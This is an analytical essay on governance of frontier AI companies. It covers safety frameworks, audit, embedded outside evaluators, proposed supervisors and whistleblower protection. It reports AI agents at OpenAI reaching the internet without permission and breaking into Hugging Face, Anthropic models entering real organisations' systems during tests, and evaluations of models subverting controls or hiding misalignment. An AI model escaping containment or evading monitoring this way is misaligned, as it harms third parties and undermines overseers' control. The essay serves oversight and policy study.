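Companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and they have made them both stricter and looser. In 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category and extended its framework to significant AI agents that only its staff use. It also stopped tracking persuasion, saying the likely harm did not fit its definition of severe. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI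 also gave less priority to safety drills, saying continuous testing was more durable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the new version clearly better but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining its reasons at length, which others have not done. But a written promise to pause helps a director who wants a delay ask management to keep its word, instead of having to win the whole argument again. The trust's directors can still vote for a pause, but they can no longer cite that promise.

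Google DeepMind gave less explanation for its changes. It used to define one danger level for automated AI research partly by example, such as doubling the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024, and it now refers to "historical rates". It had also promised to update its safety arguments, and now says that it may. Elon Musk's xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all allowed themselves, in some version of their frameworks, to take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm the facts, admit the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible for one company, but if several companies had the same clause, each would only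 have to be slightly safer than the least careful among them, and one reckless release could lower standards across the industry.

### Training and internal use come first

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions about a model. By then staff have chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run, and which incidents to treat as minor. OpenAI's 2025 framework is much stricter about release than about these earlier steps. A model at the High level for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the High level for self-improvement, the framework specifically requires only security controls, although a model that speeds up AI research could do most of its work inside the company without being released. Training has to stop only at the Critical level. The SSC's agreed powers also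 cover release most explicitly, though its right to require safety changes could plausibly apply to earlier decisions.

Internal use can reveal dangers that tests miss. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Because few people were using the model and others were watching it, staff noticed the problem, cut off access, wrote new tests, and later restored access under monitoring. This is a good argument for starting with few users, and it shows that a company can control internal access effectively when it chooses to. It also means that passing the tests before internal use is weak evidence that a model is safe to use widely.

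European Union law has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the duties to report serious incidents apply once a company puts a model on the market, but the main model behind the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never sold.

OpenAI has since begun to introduce earlier checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.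 A safety case works as a check only if someone outside the research team can reject it, so who that person is matters as much as the quality of the document.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in

The important governance question about the Hugging Face break-in is why OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its AI agents were doing. The dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

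| Date | Who | What they knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | Saw that some agents had reached the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced a security alert to the agents and decided not to stop the test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed an attack by an AI agent without knowing whose it was; OpenAI got in touch, unaware that its own models were responsible |
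| 19 July | OpenAI's investigators | Linked several break-ins inside the company and began cancelling exposed passwords and keys |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face to cancel exposed credentials, learned that it already had, and realised that the two incidents were one |
| 21 July | The public | Learned that OpenAI's models were responsible |

OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the test on 27 June but lacked the context to see what the alert meant. One team had seen something similar a month earlier, but nobody seems to have connected the two in time. Axios' account of both incidents mentions an internal team and on-call responders, but no executives or directors. The SSC's power to halt a release could not have helped, because the company was not about to release anything.

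According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its largest training runs, which it considered riskiest.

It is easy to judge OpenAI too harshly for the missed signals. Security teams see many alerts that come to nothing, and OpenAI itself concluded only "with the benefit of hindsight" that some signals could have prompted an earlier response. But outsiders know about the missed signals mainly from OpenAI's own report. The company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the sighting in May and the decision on 27 June, which most need an independent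 explanation.

OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. In June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop. The change is probably the most useful reform to come out of the incident. The new monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses.

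The company has also improved its off switch. In November it introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Research systems can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On 27 June, staff decided not to use the switch they had, so a faster one would have made little difference.

### How the frameworks score

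Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

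Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The governance scores cover who makes decisions and who advises on and challenges them, as well as audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% |
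| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI did much better on two criteria that the table leaves out, scoring 90 per cent each for its advisory group and its board committee. Most companies also gave a fairly good description of their procedure for approving or refusing a release. They were weakest on having anyone check whether staff follow that procedure.

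These scores measure what companies have published, which can differ from what they do. Google DeepMind's 12 per cent may partly reflect terse writing, and two other published assessments rate it above Meta. Anthropic's score predates its decision to drop the pause commitment. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38 per cent. The ranking is therefore less informative than the study's finding that a company would score 75 per cent, nearly four times the median, if it copied the best governance commitment its peers had made on each criterion. Companies can adopt most of these practices without any advance in AI safety research.

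### Managing risk, checking it and auditing both

Banks and other large companies usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The people who run an activity manage its risks day to day. A separate team sets limits, reviews their work and challenges them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board so that executives cannot suppress the findings.

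At an AI company, the researchers running a test would be responsible for keeping the agents contained. A risk team would decide what containment has to achieve, watch for breaches, and question decisions to continue after an alert. Auditors would look across tests rather than follow a particular one. They might pick 50 alerts that staff had closed in the past six months and find out who closed each one, what that person knew, and whether anyone had compared the alert with earlier sightings. An audit like this in early June might have revealed that nobody was responsible for considering the evidence together.

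AI companies tend not to keep these jobs fully separate. OpenAI's SAG checks the executives who appoint its members. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release and oversees how the company carries out the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belongs with the people who take risks or with those who check them. An officer who does both reviews decisions he or she helped make.

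*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditing at three levels. Auditors could examine the models, including whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are sound; the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response; or governance, including release gates and the rules for overriding them. Auditing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways to misuse a model. Auditing governance is cheaper and its findings last longer. Gomez and colleagues see value in combining all three, since a weakness at one level may show up at another.

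Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists when needed. A fully external team would be more independent, but more people outside the company would see its secrets. Auditors could do the most sensitive work in a sealed environment, or with access that expires. How often to audit is harder to settle. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss roughly three releases between visits. They suggest different schedules for different subjects, which would let auditors check fast-changing safeguards often and board procedures perhaps once a year.

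Internal auditors may add the most by reviewing how a company uses its own models internally. Outside groups already test particular models, and since November some have worked inside OpenAI, but most outside assurance does not cover what a company does with a model before release. An internal auditor is there all year and can examine a model that the company has no plans to sell.

Auditors who report to the board are of limited use if they do not examine the right things, or if the board does not act on what they find. Wells Fargo, for example, had risk managers and internal auditors throughout the years when its staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In January 2025 a US bank regulator fined the bank's former chief auditor $7 million over failures connected with the scandal.

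### The case for leaving it to executives

Rosenbacke and colleagues report a view from within the industry that companies should get the engineering right internally and let independent evaluators ask questions, much as financial auditors do. This view has considerable merit. Executives and their staff know the models best, and an alert may need an answer within minutes, too soon for a board committee to meet. Directors who had to approve every training run would soon be signing off on documents they did not understand. With the long-running model that OpenAI described in July, technical staff spotted and fixed a problem without help from directors.

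The need for speed is a strong reason to let staff stop a system without asking anyone, but a much weaker reason to let them restart it alone, because a restart can usually wait while somebody else looks at the evidence. A release can nearly always wait a few days too. The quick technical judgement in June to carry on was wrong.

Staff may also carry on because their company does not bear the whole cost of a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pausing a test costs $1 million and, if an alert is real, prevents a break-in that would do $200 million of damage, including $20 million to the company. Counting all the damage, a pause is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being real (1 ÷ 200). A team that counts only the company's losses would pause only if the chance was above 5 per cent (1 ÷ 20), so even an honest and highly skilled team could ignore an alert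 with a 3 per cent chance of being real.

A reasonable division of labour would let on-call staff stop any run at once, with no penalty for a false alarm. After a serious alert, someone who does not answer to the research team would have to approve the restart. The SSC, or its equivalent elsewhere, would receive a regular list of serious alerts, including those that staff closed without stopping anything. With such a list, OpenAI's directors could have asked about the 27 June alert before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

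## Outside evaluators, auditors and supervisors

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's missed alerts comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies and see such incidents directly. The value of that promise depends on what the outsiders may examine and publish, and on whether anyone must act on their findings.

### Three roles and their powers

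An evaluator tests a company's models or practices and reports the results. An auditor checks the company's claims against a standard someone else has set. A supervisor can order the company to stop. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access like an employee's and may see more than many auditors do, but can still only test and report.

The table below compares an outside evaluator, an auditor and a supervisor. The evaluator is Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the source for its terms at OpenAI.

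| | Evaluator: Transluce at OpenAI | Auditor: an accounting firm at a listed company | Supervisor: a Federal Reserve examiner at a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What OpenAI agrees to | The records it needs to reach an opinion | Nearly anything it asks for, by law |
| Payment | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs | The company pays | The central bank pays |
| Publication | Its own report, after redactions | A short opinion, published with the accounts | Mostly secret, apart from formal orders |
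| Power | Publish, or complain to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Refuse to approve the accounts | The central bank can order changes, restrict business and remove managers |

An evaluator's main power is publicity, so a redaction weakens an evaluator far more than it would weaken a bank supervisor, whose agency can act on findings without publishing them.

Strict audits of AI safety are hardly possible yet, because the industry has no agreed standard for how safe a model must be. An outsider can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but the company can rewrite the framework. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use, but it covers the conditions under which evaluators work rather than how safe a model must be.

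### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on 12 September. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent evaluators would work at Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and could publish without the company's editorial control. Amodei called on every frontier company to do the same.

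On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that this access had begun for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

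The publication terms are fairly generous. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

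Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That is a sensible minimum, but commercial ties can matter as much as shares. Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers, so sceptics will probably trust its findings less than METR's.

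Preparing for outside review helped Anthropic find another incident before the embedded team arrived. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed in August, while gathering material to share with METR, that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is only one case, but it suggests that people check their files more carefully when an outsider is going to read them.

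### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge the same day, promising evaluators "employee-like access". After OpenAI dismissed them in a dispute over contacts with outsiders such as METR, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, urging the company to keep Altman's promise. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

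| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, probably, the company's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
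| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

Apollo's team has the broadest brief. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will look for subversion in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

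OpenAI has a say at each stage of the work. It approves the Transluce staff who take part, though it can screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got, which should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing for OpenAI.

OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, including evidence behind their conclusions. Both can tell readers if redactions weakened a report. In Apollo's case, OpenAI cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has agreed to publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because OpenAI never sold the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

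The rule on facts learned from staff is even stricter. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and a careful evaluator would want to see the logs anyway. But asking for confirmation reveals to OpenAI that someone disclosed the information.

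Under these agreements, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the SSC, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee. This is the best feature of the agreements, though it has attracted little attention. Transluce supplies information the committee may lack, and the committee has the authority Transluce lacks, so together they come closer to a supervisor than either does alone. The arrangement still relies on the committee being willing to use what it receives.

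### Does this meet the September pledge?

Transluce's announcement states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's, though it goes beyond what outside evaluators have generally had. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

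That last condition may be the most damaging, because evaluators especially need to hear from engineers who think a manager has hidden a problem, and those engineers are unlikely to come forward if the company will know about it.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was providing deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

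Companies have good reasons to limit outsiders' access at first. Each outsider with access gives thieves another way in, and METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models. Companies also have to protect employees' private data and customers' secrets. These reasons would justify careful screening and company laptops, which OpenAI also requires, but they hardly explain why trusted assessors cannot talk to a willing engineer.

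Mowshowitz is pleased that the pilots exist and have credible partners, but he thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The accord is a voluntary safety agreement that six US companies signed on 29 September, and it sets a deadline for engaging outside auditors or evaluators. It is too soon to know whether Mowshowitz is right. A second round in 2027 would largely answer his criticism if it included open access to staff and a permanent presence, but would confirm it if it were another set of six-week projects.

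### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's 20 October review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outsider can learn from a company's own account of its risks. Anthropic published the report in August, and it covers the company's models as of 15 July, including unreleased ones. As ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, the company's report is 186 pages long and raises its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic bases this rating on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company were wrong.

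Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

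Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

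The reason for agreeing with a low rating matters more than the agreement. A rating based on strong safeguards may still hold for the next model, but one based on limited capability becomes outdated as models improve, and Anthropic was already developing better ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on the report alone. They could test whether its argument held together and compare the public and private versions, but could not tell whether the report was accurate or complete.

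METR had far more information in November, when it examined the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a finding is much more useful to a board than a general statement that risk is low, because it could affect which safeguards the company's own rules require.

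The public cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although three weeks earlier it had described a right to redact only narrow categories. METR could share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but they still don't have proof.

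METR has also shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR could publish that finding but could not make Anthropic act on it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, is more likely to get a response. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust was entitled to request an outside review of the August report and had not done so.

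### Turning evaluators into supervisors

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators are a good step, but note that no AI company has described an outsider who can stop anything. To fill this gap, *Who Can Say No?* proposes named owners for decisions, a supervisor with stop authority, and published figures for how long each model takes to build and to check.

Under the first measure, every consequential decision would have a named owner and a written record, which staff would complete before acting. The record would set out the evidence, any objections, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. A supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary with the owner's name, but objectors' names would stay private so that junior staff could speak up safely. If something went wrong, reviewers would ask whether the owner had answered the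 warnings, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

This rule would have required someone to write down why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. Doing so might not have changed that person's mind, but a supervisor who also had a record of the sighting in May could have connected the two events. The rule would need a sensible threshold, because engineers who had to complete a form for every alert would soon stop thinking about what they wrote.

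The proposed supervisor would work inside the company with an employee's access, but the company could neither pay nor dismiss them. AI companies would instead pay into a common fund run by an independent body. A supervisor with a concern would go first to a named executive, then to the board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. If these steps didn't resolve the concern, the supervisor could block one of a few listed actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sealed-off test environment. An emergency stop would be short unless the independent body extended it, and the company could appeal quickly.

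Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20 per cent of the independent body's money. The fund would then need at least five contributors, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not start it on their own, but investors could also contribute.

The supervisor's power would come from a contract, and a company facing an expensive stop could leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit this and expect a lasting system to need a law. Their precedent is the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central bank, published what it found, and suspended or expelled some members. Expulsion harmed those banks because they needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another, but AI companies do not depend on each other in that way. The pressure would have to come from cloud providers, insurers and large customers who refused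 to deal with an unsupervised company, and many of them profit from fast releases.

### Evidence from banks and aircraft

Good experimental evidence supports changing who pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, central payment may explain only part of the improvement. The results may also not fully carry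 over to AI, since judging whether a model is deceptive is far harder than measuring pollution.

Supervision seems to work in banking too. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. Those that received more held safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This should somewhat reassure AI companies that expect a supervisor to ruin their business, though the study covers normal supervision and not the most drastic orders.

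Credit Suisse is a harder case for the proposal, because the bank collapsed even though Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, already had most of what Rosenbacke and colleagues want. FINMA funds its work through fees and levies on the institutions it oversees, and it can withdraw a bank's licence. By its own account, published in December 2023, it conducted 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. These led to 382 demands for action, of which 113 concerned high or critical risks.

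FINMA had enough information, but one of its problems was that it could not impose fines, which left it few useful options between a reprimand and a drastic intervention. A supervisor who can only halt an entire training run might similarly hesitate for months over an order that could cost billions. Supervisors would use smaller powers more often, such as cutting the number of staff allowed to use a model, requiring closer monitoring, or delaying a release by two weeks. Their job would be easier than FINMA's in one respect. Strong action against a weak bank can start the panic the regulator fears, whereas OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 did the company no obvious lasting harm.

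Oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX failed for different reasons. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ample power to refuse to certify the aircraft, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the House of Representatives. Boeing also made the flight-control software involved in both crashes more powerful late in the design, and key FAA officials did not know.

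Embedded evaluators avoid the first of these problems because their own organisations employ them, but they still face the second, since they might never learn of a late change to a model or its safeguards. Requiring the company to report such changes would help more than embedding another evaluator.

The FAA relied on Boeing's staff partly because it could not afford to replace them. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to take over all such work across the industry. AI supervisors would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and the companies pay them very well. Supervisors will probably have to rely on company staff for some tests and choose which of those to repeat independently.

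Assessors who work too closely with a company also risk becoming deferential to it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. Beim's report described examiners who deferred to the banks they worked in. Regulators often rotate examiners to limit this. OpenAI's short pilots also reduce the risk, but they leave assessors little time to learn where to look.

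### When reviews take longer than models

Under the third measure in *Who Can Say No?*, each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team with full access took to review it. The review's scope would be fixed in advance so that nobody could declare the review finished early. Rosenbacke and colleagues are worried about "review debt", which builds up when a company moves on to the next model before anyone has resolved important questions about the last. They do not claim that a review must take less time than training, or that a review completed on schedule must be right.

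Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and one outside team reviews the models in order, taking six months for each.

| Model | Finished in month | Review starts | Review ends | Wait for the result | Newer models finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 months | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 8 months | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 10 months | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 12 months | 3 |
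| 5 | 16 | 24 | 30 | 14 months | 3 |
| 6 | 20 | 30 | 36 | 16 months | 4 |

The company builds three models a year and the team reviews two, so the backlog grows by one model a year. By the third year, the team delivers its verdict on a model that four others have superseded. The verdict may still reveal a flaw that the newer models share, but it comes too late to inform the decision to use or release the model reviewed.

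A second team would stop the backlog from growing, since two teams could review four models a year. Each result would still arrive six months after the model, and two months after its successor. Extra reviewers can shorten this delay only by dividing the work, and some of it, such as watching a model's behavior over long tasks, is hard to divide.

The company could also hold back each model until that model's review was complete. With two teams, it could still release three models a year, each six months later. With one team, it could release only two a year. The delay with two teams is much less of a burden than it sounds, because it does not build up from one model to the next. But the rule would have to limit internal use too, or the company could use a model to help build its successor before the review was complete.

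The numbers in the example are invented, but real reviews can also lag behind new models. METR published its October review 14 weeks after the date of Anthropic's assessment of its models. By then METR had already released a summary of its tests of a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. The October review covered only one section of one report and involved no new testing, so six months for a thorough review of a model does not seem excessive.

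Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish a rule listing the checks it must complete before its next major step. The supervisor would keep the records, because a company could improve its figures by counting its building time from a later date. A company that stopped while its rivals carried on could lose its place at the frontier, so the rule would become binding only once a set number of companies had signed up. Until then, a company could ignore its own rule but would have to do so publicly.

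## Protecting employees who object

Outside reviewers can only investigate problems they know to look for. Like boards and regulators, they depend on employees for bad news, and employees who pass it on may anger the people who decide their pay.

Fraud research gives a rough idea of how much employees help expose wrongdoing and what happens to them afterwards. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the securities regulator 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. AI staff may find it even harder to speak up, because fraud is illegal, while an AI researcher may have only an ambiguous test result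 about something no law forbids.

### From a manager to the public

Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the procedure for launching a rocket, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. But this procedure depends on what the people who answer have been told. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, which killed seven astronauts in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know of the objection.

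A concern raised at an AI company can get lost in similar ways. The protections below apply in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, unless the table lists another place.

| Who hears the concern | What protects the employee | What can stop the message |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | State law, if the concern qualifies | The manager thinks it minor, or caused the problem |
| Safety team or hotline | An anonymous channel, which the largest developers must provide | The team can only advise; few people knew the facts, so colleagues can guess who spoke |
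| Board | The same state law, if the report goes through that channel | Executives summarise it, or it arrives after the decision |
| Regulator | State or federal law, if the concern qualifies | Officials lack the expertise or the power to act |
| Public | Very little in the US; EU law in limited cases | Confidentiality agreements, lawsuits, fear of losing shares |

SB 53, California's AI safety law, requires the anonymous channel. The company must update the employee who made a report every month and pass reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. Major models appear almost every quarter, so a warning could reach the board after the release it was about.

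Directors should not assume that few hotline reports mean few problems. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that US companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be only because well-run companies attract more reports, but the finding is still evidence against treating complaints as a sign of failure.

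### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements and dropped them that July.

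In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

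OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). That answer was weak because Sam Altman still sat on the committee, which would have received any complaint about him.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving so few details. The complaint is reasonable, since readers could not judge how serious the danger was, but the signatories were asking for permission to give those details. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reported that one of them, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI with changing its exit terms but warned that employees might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit.

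### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post that received more than 115 million views within days, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

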